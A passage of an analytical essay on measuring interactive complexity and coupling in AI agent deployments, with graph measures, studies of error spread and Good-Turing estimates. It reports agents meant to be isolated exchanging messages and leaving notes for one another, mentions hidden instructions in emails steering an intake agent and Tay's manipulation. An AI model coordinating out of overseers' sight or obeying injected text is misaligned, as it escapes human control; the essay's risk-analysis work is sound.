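Most of these correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which is about 29% for the first metric and only 7% for the last. For four of the metrics, the lower confidence limit falls below the cut-off. Sammarco required only that the limits exclude zero, which they do, so he had grounds to say that these metrics were related to the total. There is much less reason to think all four would pass the cut-off in another study.

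The experiment also included very few designs. The metrics describe the system, not the person using it, so their values could change only with the task or the version. That gives six combinations, which is few for choosing among 15 metrics, because many different sets of weights would fit them equally well. Sammarco estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling his data. This shows how far the results depend on which people took part, but not whether the same metrics would matter in a different lighting system, let alone a mining machine.

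Sammarco measured three of the 13 attributes he found in Perrow's work, all from the list for interactive complexity. He measured none of the five attributes of tight coupling, such as lack of slack. His graph shows that the lights depend on the motion sensor, but not how much time anyone has to correct a false reading.

Sammarco's outcome measure was people's perceptions, which overlap with the property he was trying to predict. Perrow's signs of interactive complexity include indirect information and limited understanding, which are close to poor observability and poor predictability. One question in the usability section asked the volunteers to rate the complexity of the task. So the experiment mainly tested whether one aspect of interactive complexity, how the parts are arranged, goes with another, what people understand. The finding that the two can rise together is useful, but Sammarco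 had no accident data, so he could not test whether either leads to accidents.

He acknowledged that he had tested only one system, on a fairly uniform group of people mostly in technical jobs, and that his metrics could not give the probability of an accident. He also suggested that engineers were less likely to give poor ratings because they are used to technical systems. If that is right, the general public would have found the complex version even more confusing.

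Of the five requirements, the study best meets independence from accident history, because an analyst can calculate the metrics before anyone has built the system. The metrics have units, such as paths and arrows, and the hazard stays much the same because the study compares two versions of one lighting system. The study does not meet the requirement for fresh cases, because Sammarco used the same data to select the five metrics and to show that they worked. Someone could calculate only those five for a different system and test whether they predict which version people find confusing. They could do the same for propagation cost, the share of ordered pairs of parts in which a change to the first can reach the second.

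### Rating AI by judgment

Attempts to apply Perrow's dimensions to AI have relied more on judgment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a scheme for rating an AI model together with the system around it. The analyst lists the "targets" the AI can affect, such as a valve, the flow through it and the chemical reaction downstream. For each target, the analyst rates the coupling and the complexity of the interactions, then looks up the combination in a table to find the risk of a system accident. For example, high coupling gives a medium risk if the interactions are linear and a catastrophic risk if they are complex.

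They tried the scheme on the Roomba robot vacuum, the fictional spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech on Twitter in 2016.

| System and target | Coupling | Interactions | Accident risk | Maximum damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba: movement | Medium | Moderate | Medium | $200 |
| Roomba: cleanliness of the floor | Low | Linear | Low | $0 |
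| HAL: life support | High | Moderate | High | $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL: navigation | Low | Moderate | Low | $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL: relations with the crew | Medium | Complex | High | $5 billion |
| Tay: posts | High | Complex | Catastrophic | Loss of reputation |

Williams and Yampolskiy give the chatbot Tay a worse accident rating than a computer in charge of a crew's air, so someone who sorted their table by accident risk would deal with offensive posts before a loss of oxygen. They sensibly put the possible damage in a separate column, as Perrow's critics would want. But they blur the distinction between the risk of an accident and the damage it could do by calling the highest risk "catastrophic", and they describe the same rating as the risk of an accident in one place and its severity in another.

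The meaning of coupling also changes from case to case. Williams and Yampolskiy define it by the number and strength of the AI's connections with other parts. But they rated HAL's navigation as loosely coupled because manoeuvres take a long time and the crew plans them well in advance, which is a judgment about slack. They rated Tay as tightly coupled because interactions on a social network are highly coupled, which seems to be a judgment about connections. A system with many slow connections could therefore get either rating.

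The scale has a similar problem. Williams and Yampolskiy ask for a coupling score from one to five, but also say that only three broad categories make sense because finer ones would probably be arbitrary. They don't say which scores count as medium. They call the rating of complexity "ultimately subjective", since a process that confuses a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. Perrow would have agreed, but they don't specify whose experience the analyst should assume. Several people could rate the same systems separately to see how much this matters, but Williams and Yampolskiy report no such comparison.

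Their questions about human intervention are more promising. They cover how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, how well people can observe the system, how often someone checks it and how easily an operator can correct a failure. The delay and the frequency of checks can be measured in ordinary units. How easily a failure can be corrected depends partly on whether a backup can take over, which is one of Perrow's signs of loose coupling. These questions are arguably closer to his idea of tight coupling than the coupling score is, but the answers are not used in the table that gives the accident risk.

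Tay's rating also shows how an accident can influence the score meant to predict it. Williams and Yampolskiy judged that Tay's observability was probably zero or one out of five because Microsoft's engineers had failed to notice the accident. They dealt with hindsight more carefully for HAL. Knowing the story, they gave HAL two out of three for its potential to escape human control, but they suggested that zero would be fairer because its engineers had said before the accident that it was perfectly safe. The same raters were judging the same story, so the difference came entirely from knowing the ending.

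Williams and Yampolskiy did not test the scheme on a larger set of systems. They had looked through the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that eight involved some degree of malicious intent, but they did not rate the systems involved. Even if they had, they would have had no accident-free systems to compare them with, because the database contains only failures. After they had rated the Roomba, a case turned up in which a similar robot had caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. They acknowledged that this was more harm than they had expected. The case shows how hard it is to imagine what even a simple machine might do, though it counts against their damage estimate rather than their accident rating.

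Without a proper unit, it is also hard to know whether their advice would work. They recommend reducing complexity and adding centralised control when the accident risk is medium or higher, but they also say that centralisation lowers complexity and raises coupling. A company that followed the advice might make its system less complex but more tightly coupled, and it couldn't use the scheme to tell whether the system had become safer overall.

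In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) take a simpler approach, reproducing Perrow's chart with four of his examples and adding one point for "Current AI" and another for "Future AI Models". They explain their reasoning but give no rule for placing the points. They consider current models complex because nobody can fully interpret how a large neural network will respond to new inputs. Since few systems connect several models, they consider current models not tightly coupled, but they say this is likely to change.

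Some of their own examples don't fit a single point. They describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to speech recognition, credit cards and outside apps, and mention children who used Amazon's Alexa to order toys without their parents realising. People already had these assistants at home, so at least some AI in use at the time was tightly coupled. A translation tool whose user reads every sentence before sending it has much more slack, so one point can't represent both. A point from 2023 also may not represent either a few years later.

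Machine translation also shows why a measure must specify what counts as a part. Bianchi and colleagues explain that older translation programs worked in separate steps, with checks that could stop an error from spreading. A single neural network now does everything, and nobody can easily see where a mistake began. A diagram of the network would have fewer parts and connections, so counting those would make the new program look simpler, while counting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, would make it look more complex. Bianchi and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but nobody can tell from that figure how a voice assistant might interact with someone's credit card.

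They add two properties, availability and incompleteness. Availability is how easily people can obtain and run an AI model, and incompleteness means models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both could affect the number of accidents, but neither is complexity or coupling. Wide availability means more deployments, so there will be more accidents even if each deployment is as safe as before. Incompleteness makes component failures more common. If researchers combined all four properties into one score, they could not tell which one had predicted an accident.

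Bianchi and colleagues also say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not consider it a system accident. Anyone who tests a measure on AI incidents will therefore need to publish their rule for deciding which incidents count as system accidents.

They suggest that a car controlled partly through a language model should ask the driver to confirm an operation before carrying it out, which would loosen the coupling between the model and the brakes or steering. A manufacturer could easily test this by installing a confirmation screen in half of a test fleet and recording how long each request waits, how often drivers cancel a mistaken one and how often they approve it without looking.

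## Can a dependency graph measure interactive complexity?

A dependency graph can show how many ways the parts of an AI deployment can affect each other, which is one aspect of interactive complexity. Like any record of a design, it leaves out unplanned links and what people understand about the system. Even for known links, common graph measures can rank the same designs in opposite orders. Studies also suggest that failures in a team of AI agents depend heavily on whether the agents check what they receive, which an ordinary graph doesn't record.

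### Drawing the graph

An analyst draws a point for each part of the deployment and an arrow from each part to every other part it can affect directly. The parts include models, agents, tools, data stores and people. An arrow may stand for a call from an agent to a tool, data that passes from one program to another, a memory that several agents share, or a permission, such as an agent's right to change customer accounts.

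Each arrow should run from the part that has an effect to the part it affects, even if the request went the other way. If an agent looks up a record, the arrow runs from the database to the agent, because a wrong record can mislead the agent. If the agent can also edit the record, a second arrow runs from the agent to the database. If a supervisor can pause an agent, an arrow runs from her to the agent, but one runs back to her only if she can see what the agent is doing.

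The analyst can draw the arrows from the deployment's settings and permissions, or from logs of what the parts have sent each other. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how errors spread among AI agents, uses logs, and draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first agent's output appears in the second agent's input.

The two sources can produce very different graphs. If an agent is allowed to close customer accounts but has never done so, a graph of permissions has an arrow from the agent to the accounts, while a graph of logs doesn't. For interactive complexity, permissions are probably the better source, because they include links that people rarely use and may have forgotten. An analyst can also draw this graph before the deployment has run, so no accident can influence it. But companies often grant agents far more access than they need, and then nearly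 everything has an arrow to everything else. It would be sensible to draw both graphs and report which one the scores come from.

### Three designs for the same job

Suppose a company uses AI to handle refund requests. An intake agent summarises each email for a policy agent, which decides whether the customer qualifies. A refund agent then instructs a payment tool, which records the payment in an accounts database. If each part affects only the next one, the dependency graph is a chain of five points and four arrows.

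The company is considering two changes. In the first, the intake agent would read the accounts database before it handles the next email, which would add an arrow from the last part to the first. In the second, the three agents would share a memory that each can read and write, which would add a sixth point and six arrows.

Four measures are easy to calculate for these designs. Sammarco used two of them for his lighting system, cyclomatic complexity (arrows minus points, plus 2) and out-degree (the number of arrows leaving a part). A feedback loop is a route along the arrows that returns to where it started without passing through any other part twice. Propagation cost is the share of ordered pairs of parts in which a change to the first part can reach the second, directly or indirectly. The pairs include each part paired with itself.

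| Design | Cyclomatic complexity | Highest out-degree | Feedback loops | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 15/25 = 60% |
| Chain with an arrow from last to first | 5 − 5 + 2 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 25/25 = 100% |
| Chain with a shared memory | 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 | 3 | 6 | 27/36 = 75% |

In the chain, a change to the first part can reach all five parts, a change to the second can reach four, and so on, which gives 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs out of 25. With the extra arrow, every part can reach every other. With the shared memory, the three agents and the memory can each reach all six parts, the payment tool can reach itself and the database, and the database can reach only itself, for a total of 24 + 2 + 1 = 27 pairs out of 36.

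A company that wanted the less complex design would therefore choose the loop if it used cyclomatic complexity and the shared memory if it used propagation cost.

The shared memory seems closer to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. In the loop, a wrong entry in the database can eventually affect everything, but it can travel by only one route, so staff can trace it back. With the shared memory, the refund agent might write a mistaken note that the intake agent reads and repeats in its next summary. The policy agent could then find the mistake in two places and treat it as confirmed. Staff who investigated later would have trouble tracing the mistake to its source.

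Propagation cost mostly measures how far a fault could spread. Even the plain five-part chain scores 60%, although it is about as linear as a system can be. The score also makes longer chains look slightly safer. A chain of *n* parts scores (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which is 75% for two parts and 52.5% for twenty. A single part scores 100%, because its only pair is with itself.

Cyclomatic complexity has a different weakness. It ignores the direction of the arrows, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from a loop. An arrow from the first part of the chain to the last also raises the score from 1 to 2, even though it creates no feedback loop and lets no part reach anything it couldn't reach before.

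Neither measure captures common-mode connections well. Suppose all three agents run on one AI model, and the analyst adds it to the chain as a sixth point with an arrow to each agent. Cyclomatic complexity rises from 1 to 3, but propagation cost falls slightly, from 60% to 58%, even though a fault in the model could cause errors in all three agents at once. The model's out-degree of 3 is the clearest sign of the problem. An analyst would do better to report all four measures than to choose one.

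### What software engineers have measured

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin used this kind of map to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. They recorded the dependencies in a design structure matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each design element. They chose versions of the two programs with similar numbers of source files, which matters because propagation cost varies with size. They also followed Mozilla through a deliberate redesign. In *Hidden Structure* (2013), Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak applied network methods to a large sample of software releases and identified three basic architectural patterns.

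This work shows that people can map real systems with thousands of parts in a consistent way. But it compared designs with each other, so it doesn't establish that a higher score means more accidents. AI deployments are also harder to map than ordinary programs. Software can extract the dependencies between source files from the code, but an agent may choose which tool to call or which document to read while it is working.

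### Do more connected teams of agents fail more?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of agent structures. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so differences in results should come mainly from how the agents were organised.

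The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others and checks their results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers.

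The table shows their results next to the graph measures for a team of three agents, plus the orchestrator or joining step where there is one. The measures count an arrow in each direction wherever two agents exchange messages. The hybrid score is a range because it depends on how many pairs of workers exchange messages directly.

| Structure | Cyclomatic complexity | Propagation cost | Success rate | Coordination failures | Trace-level error factor |
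|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 100% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 1 | 44% | 37.0% | 0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 4 | 100% | 46.3% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 100% | 47.7% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 6 to 10 | 100% | 45.2% | 12.4% | 5.1 |

The column for coordination failures is the closest to Perrow's concerns. It covers misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents with different ideas of the current situation. These failures rise in the same order as cyclomatic complexity, while propagation cost is the same for the last three teams. This is mildly encouraging for cyclomatic complexity, but there are only four teams, and the independent agents never communicate, so they could hardly have coordination failures. The order also depends on what counts as a part. If the analyst adds a step that collects the decentralised agents' votes, that team's cyclomatic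 complexity rises from 5 to 7, which may be higher than the hybrid team's.

Overall success doesn't follow the graph measures. The independent team has the simplest graph of the four and does worst. Communication gives agents new ways to fail, but it also lets them catch ordinary mistakes. Independent agents lost track of earlier information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes interactions that make existing failures more or less common from interactions that create new kinds of failure. Interactive complexity is mainly about the second, so a measure of it could be valid even if it didn't predict the total number of mistakes.

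Kim and colleagues estimated the error factor of 17.2 for independent agents from the agents' records of their work, as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. It can't mean that the team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already fails about 53% of the time. The factor is therefore weaker evidence against the two graph measures than it seems, even though the team that scores lowest on both has the highest factor.

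*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a theorem that makes the same point. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of making an error, and any one error spoils the result, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most *np*. Three agents that each make an error 10% of the time would spoil the result 27.1% of the time, 2.7 times as often as one agent. On this definition, three agents can fail at most three times as often as one, so a factor of 17.2 is impossible.

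Kim and colleagues also compared failure rates directly and found that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The average success rates in the table give slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 for decentralised teams to 1.18 for independent ones. After controlling for other features of coordination, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship between the larger, trace-level factor and success (p = .658).

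More generally, measures of how agents coordinated added little to the predictions. A statistical model that used the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success on data not used to fit it. Adding measures such as message density and the error factor raised this to 36.3%, and allowing the measures to interact raised it to 37.3%.

The same team structure can help with one task and hurt with another. Centralised teams of agents did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could study different documents in parallel, but 50.3% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The graph of the team is identical in both cases, so an analyst who wants to predict failures has to describe the task as well.

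These were also benchmark tasks, and most of the failures were presumably wrong answers rather than system accidents. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may make fewer mistakes or notice more of each other's.

### When a loop helps

Perrow counted feedback loops as a sign of complexity, but in a team of AI agents a loop may allow the team to correct a fault. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding a loop to ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of staff at a software company and work originally moved through a fixed sequence. With the loop, the process ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with all the review comments, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

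With the loop, ChatDev completed 13 of 32 programming tasks (40.6%) instead of 8 (25.0%), a difference small enough that luck may account for some of it. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, its success rate rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. The loop also came with a new check, which may explain the improvement. But a graph would record only the loop, and most of the measures above would rate the better design as more complex.

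Cemri and colleagues' main project was a list of 14 ways teams of agents fail, which they applied to 1,642 records of agents at work. Three experts who labelled the same records reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is much better evidence of reliability than anyone has for Perrow's chart, and it suggests researchers could label the outcomes consistently enough to test a graph measure against them.

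They would need to choose the outcomes carefully, though. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or didn't know when to stop. Another 24% came from poor checking of the final result. The remaining 32% were classed as "inter-agent misalignment", but the largest group in that category, 13.2% of all failures, was agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. That leaves at most about 19% of failures that were clearly about how agents dealt with each other. A graph measure tested against all failures would have the same problem as Wolf's refinery index, because most of them have little to do with interactions.

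A second comparison is more favourable to the graph approach. Like ChatDev, MetaGPT simulates a software company, but it arranges its agents like an assembly line, whereas ChatDev's agents converse in pairs. Cemri and colleagues ran both on the same programming tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures of design and misalignment, as expected if a more linear arrangement has fewer unwanted interactions, but 1.56 times as many checking failures. The two systems also give their agents different instructions, so the arrangement may not fully explain these differences.

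### How a false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues studied spread more directly by following a single false claim through a team of agents. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it stated the claim or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim in order to reject it. In their model, each agent that has adopted the claim has a chance *β* of passing it along each outgoing arrow in every round. An agent that has adopted it has a chance *δ* of dropping it. If *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the chances that the agents upstream have adopted the claim, the chance that they persuade an agent that hasn't is:

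*1 − (1 − βs<sub>1</sub>)(1 − βs<sub>2</sub>) …*

They estimated *β* at 0.37 for a team in which every agent talks to every other. One upstream agent holding the false claim would therefore persuade the next agent 37% of the time, two would persuade it 60%, and three 75%.

From this they derived a condition for a rare false claim to keep growing:

*β × ρ > δ*

Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the graph, roughly the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. In the refund company's plain chain, all routes end at the database, so *ρ* is 0. In the loop, there is always exactly one next step, so *ρ* is 1. With the shared memory, the number of routes about doubles with each step, and *ρ* is 2.05. The shared memory is therefore the more worrying change by both spectral radius and cyclomatic complexity. Unlike cyclomatic complexity, the spectral radius depends on the direction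 of the arrows, and a harmless shortcut would not change it.

The condition may not help much in practice, because the agents hardly ever dropped a false claim. The table gives the estimates for four arrangements and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end.

| Arrangement | Chance of passing on (*β*) | Chance of dropping (*δ*) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (agents around a hub) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
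| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh (all linked to all) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Any graph with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so every such graph would meet the condition for growth, and the condition couldn't separate a mildly risky design from a very risky one. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, which suggests that a false claim won't keep growing, but a claim that starts at the top can still reach nearly everyone by moving down the chain.

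The model's curves matched the observed spread closely. But Xie and colleagues estimated *β* and *δ* separately for each arrangement, so the match shows that the model can describe spread after the fact. To predict how a claim would spread through a new design, they would need both values in advance, and the graph doesn't provide them.

The hub in the star arrangement is a common-mode connection, and the false claim reached every agent. Yet Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, which also had a hub, made fewer factual errors than single agents. The two studies measured different things, but much of the difference in results probably comes from what the hub does. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator compared the workers' reasoning before using it. On a dependency graph, that orchestrator would look the same as a hub that passes messages on unchecked.

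Checking matters in simpler arrangements too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. This chain would have the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity. In another case, the agents did plenty of checking by criticising each other's views, but this made the answer worse because the minority gave up a correct opinion under pressure to agree.

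Nobody seems to have tested graph measures properly against the failures of AI agents in real use. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), existing methods for diagnosing failures in teams of agents rely mainly on records of what the agents did and don't explicitly use the pattern of communication between them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for such teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so a company testing a graph measure would miss many failures if it counted only crashes and error messages. It also found that AI models asked to judge the cause of a failure may disagree.

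### Monitored links

Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposed dividing complex, tightly coupled systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this is less efficient. Suppose the refund company also has five parts that handle deliveries, and that the refund and delivery parts each form a loop. If one arrow runs each way between the two units, every part can reach every other, and propagation cost is 100%. Cutting both arrows confines a fault to its own unit and lowers propagation cost to 50%. The company may want to keep the arrows, though, because the refund agents need to know whether a parcel arrived.

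A monitor on each link would let these messages through while giving someone a chance to stop a bad one. An ordinary graph doesn't show this benefit. If the analyst draws each monitor as a new part in the middle of an arrow, propagation cost stays at 100% and cyclomatic complexity at 4. To show the benefit, each arrow needs a number for the share of faults that get through. If faults always spread within a unit but each monitor stops 90% of those that try to cross, the weighted propagation cost is 50% plus a tenth of the other 50%, which is 55%.

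Perrow also warned that safety features added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents, and he wanted designers to include them from the start. The graph can help reveal this risk if the analyst draws everything a monitor can do. For example, the company might use one monitor for both links and let it pause the payment tool in one unit and the dispatch tool in the other. Cyclomatic complexity would rise from 4 to 7, and a fault in the monitor could stop refunds and deliveries at once. Two separate monitors that can only hold a message would avoid this.

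The company could estimate the number on each arrow by sending deliberately wrong messages through a test copy of the system, such as a report that a parcel arrived before the customer ordered it. It should record how many of these messages the monitor stops and how many correct ones it delays, since staff may switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often.

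## Can interactions that nobody foresaw be counted?

People can count unforeseen interactions once they have happened and estimate how often new ones will turn up, even though nobody can list them in advance. Both methods could work for AI deployments, but they miss interactions that leave no record. The estimate can also fail as soon as someone updates a model.

### The objection in principle

A designer's dependency graph includes the links she knows about, but interactive complexity is largely about the links she doesn't know about. She probably knows nearly every link in a simple system but may miss many in a complicated one, so her omissions make complex systems look simpler than they are. Two systems could each have 20 drawn arrows, while one has a single undrawn link and the other has 15. Their scores would be equal, and counting the drawn arrows more carefully wouldn't reveal the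 difference.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer argues that normal accidents are impossible to predict even in principle. In a working plant, valves stick and labels cover warning lights all the time. Nothing distinguishes the few small faults that are about to combine into an accident from the many that will do no harm, so investigators can identify the dangerous ones only afterwards.

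This argument applies to particular accidents, though. It rules out a list of unforeseen interactions, but not an estimate of how common they are. A life insurer can't say which of its customers will die this year, but it can estimate how many will. Downer himself accepts that normal accidents are more likely in complex, tightly coupled systems, so he must think people can know something about how likely they are.

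### Mistaken beliefs about a part

Some accidents would surprise even someone with a complete map of the links. Downer's example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's metal skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a crack would open one flap and let the pressure out safely. Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivets, but they thought inspectors would catch them long before they became dangerous. On this aircraft, a row of tiny cracks suddenly joined into one long crack that the straps couldn't stop.

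Boeing's engineers had tested the design by pressurising and depressurising a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they planned for in an aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. But the section was new and properly bonded, and they tested it in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air, and faults in the bonding had let salt water in between the sheets of metal.

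Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technical belief that turns out to be wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. The engineers could have graphed every panel, strap and rivet in the 737 and still been wrong about what the straps would do. An AI company could make the same kind of mistake. It might draw an arrow from customers' emails to its intake agent and conclude from thousands of tests that the agent ignores any instructions hidden in the emails. If a new wording then gets the agent to follow such instructions, the company's belief was wrong even though its graph was correct.

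A measure of interactive complexity needn't predict epistemic accidents. Downer expects these more often in highly innovative systems, and he expects them to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief that caused them. The exact coincidence behind a normal accident like Three Mile Island might never happen again. Researchers who test a measure should therefore count normal and epistemic accidents separately, although people will disagree about some cases. For example, Perrow cited accidents caused by a faulty cargo door on the DC-10 airliner as normal accidents, but Downer thinks they were not.

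Downer admits that innovativeness is as hard to measure as complexity and coupling. But engineers had decades of experience with aluminium when the Aloha accident surprised them, whereas a company may have only a few weeks' experience with a new AI model.

### Comparing the design with what happened

An analyst can find unforeseen links by comparing two graphs. Before deployment, the designers draw a graph of every link they intend. Later, the analyst draws a second graph from logs of what the parts actually sent, read and changed. Any link that appears only in the second graph is unplanned.

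The designed graph has to show what the designers intended, which may be much less than the software permits. Suppose the refund company intended a chain of five parts joined by four links, but the logs show six links. One extra link runs from the accounts database to the intake agent, which had permission to read the database although nobody expected it to. The other runs from the refund agent to the policy agent, which nobody had permitted. Two of the six links, or 33%, are therefore unplanned. If the company had compared the logs with its permissions instead, it would have found only the second. It should record the two separately, because the first requires a decision about permissions, while the second means that a barrier has failed.

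When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A graph of the intended design would have had no arrows between these agents. The investigators' records also missed a small part of the communication.

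A traced graph is useful only if someone looks at it in time. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI's investigation found agents had already left notes for one another during training runs in May. Routinely comparing the two graphs might have revealed the problem weeks before the attack. It would also have given a score that didn't depend on knowing about the accident.

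Companies would need rules to make their counts comparable. If 100 agents all read and write one shared file, an analyst who treats the file as a part will draw 200 arrows, while one who draws arrows directly between the agents will draw 9,900. The length of the record also matters, since more links will usually appear in a year of logs than in a week. And a company could get a perfect score by drawing an arrow between every pair of parts in its original design. To discourage this, companies should also report how many intended links never appeared in the logs.

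Some unplanned links don't appear in logs. A tracing program would not have recorded the oil that seeped from the tanker's cargo into its engine room. Similarly, two agents that seem unconnected could affect each other by slowing down a computer they share, and the logs would not show this unless someone had thought to record the computer's speed.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Traced graphs show only interactions that have already happened. To estimate how many are still to come, an analyst can use a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate, which also carries the name of his colleague I. J. Good, is:

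*chance that the next run shows a new pattern ≈ number of patterns seen exactly once ÷ number of runs*

Suppose the refund company records 2,000 runs and notes each run's pattern, the set of links it used. If 60 patterns occurred exactly once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%.

To see why this works, we can imagine picking one of the 2,000 runs at random and looking for its pattern among the other 1,999. The pattern will be missing only if the run is one of the 60, so the chance is 3%. The next run will be in almost the same position, because the company will compare it with 2,000 earlier runs instead of 1,999.

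Counting just one pattern per run matters. If the company counted links separately, all 60 links seen once could have come from a single strange run. Dividing 60 by 2,000 would then give an expected 0.03 new links per run, but the chance that the next run contained any new link could be far below 3%.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. He compared this to ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number of rare ones they have found. In his example, a fuzzer tested a program that reads images, and each new path through the program's code counted as a new pattern. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million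 inputs, only 95 such paths were left, and the chance had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. A simpler estimate, based on how long ago the last new path had appeared, sometimes changed ten-thousandfold within seconds.

The Good-Turing estimate partly answers an old objection to drawing conclusions from software tests. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes how the computer scientist John Rushby compared software with a bridge. Engineers can test a bridge at a few points because it behaves much the same at the points in between, but software may do something completely different when its input changes slightly. The estimate uses only how often unfamiliar behaviour has turned up, and doesn't assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. It can therefore be accurate even if nobody knows what the next new pattern will be.

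The estimate can also give a rough upper limit on the chance of harm. If no run so far has been harmful, any harmful pattern must be among the unseen ones. This holds only if the company includes the outcome in its definition of a pattern, so that a run that uses familiar links but pays the wrong customer counts as new. The company also has to recognise the harm. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger a security flaw without any sign of it, and a payment to the wrong customer may look ordinary in a log.

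### How precise is the estimate?

A sample of 2,000 runs is small for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest error to expect, which holds with probability 1 − *γ* for *N* independent runs:

*error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)*

For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the limit on the error is about 11 percentage points, so the refund company's 3% could be anything from 0% to about 14%. The formula covers the worst case, and the error will usually be much smaller. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* runs. For 2,000 runs, that means a typical error below 2.2 percentage points, which is still large next to an estimate of 3%. To guarantee an error of at most one point with the same confidence, the company would need about 257,000 runs.

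The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a pattern. If the refund company records only whether a run finished, it will soon have seen every pattern, and the estimate will be close to zero. If it includes the full text of every message, nearly every run will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to samples from language models. Its estimate can be too high because differently worded versions of the same thing can count as separate patterns.

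In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use data from wearable motion sensors to show how much the definition of a state matters. They first sorted the data into 14 activities, then used the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to divide these into 44 and finally 78 states. As the states became narrower, a larger share of the same data fell into states with too few examples.

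Using an even finer division, Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of their own sensor data fell into states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions and concluded that this lack of coverage is a general feature of machine learning. But narrow enough categories would produce a high figure for almost any data. They also calculated these results from the observed share of each state, which gives unseen states a probability of zero. Their figures therefore measure only how thinly the data cover the known states and can't be used to estimate how much remains unseen.

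Even with a sensible definition of a pattern, a company whose customers make unusual requests will see more new patterns than one running the same software whose customers all ask for the same thing. An analyst comparing two designs should therefore give both the same requests and use the same definition. If 3% of runs still show a new pattern in one design and 0.1% in the other, the first probably surprises its staff more often, which is fairly close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

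### When the system changes

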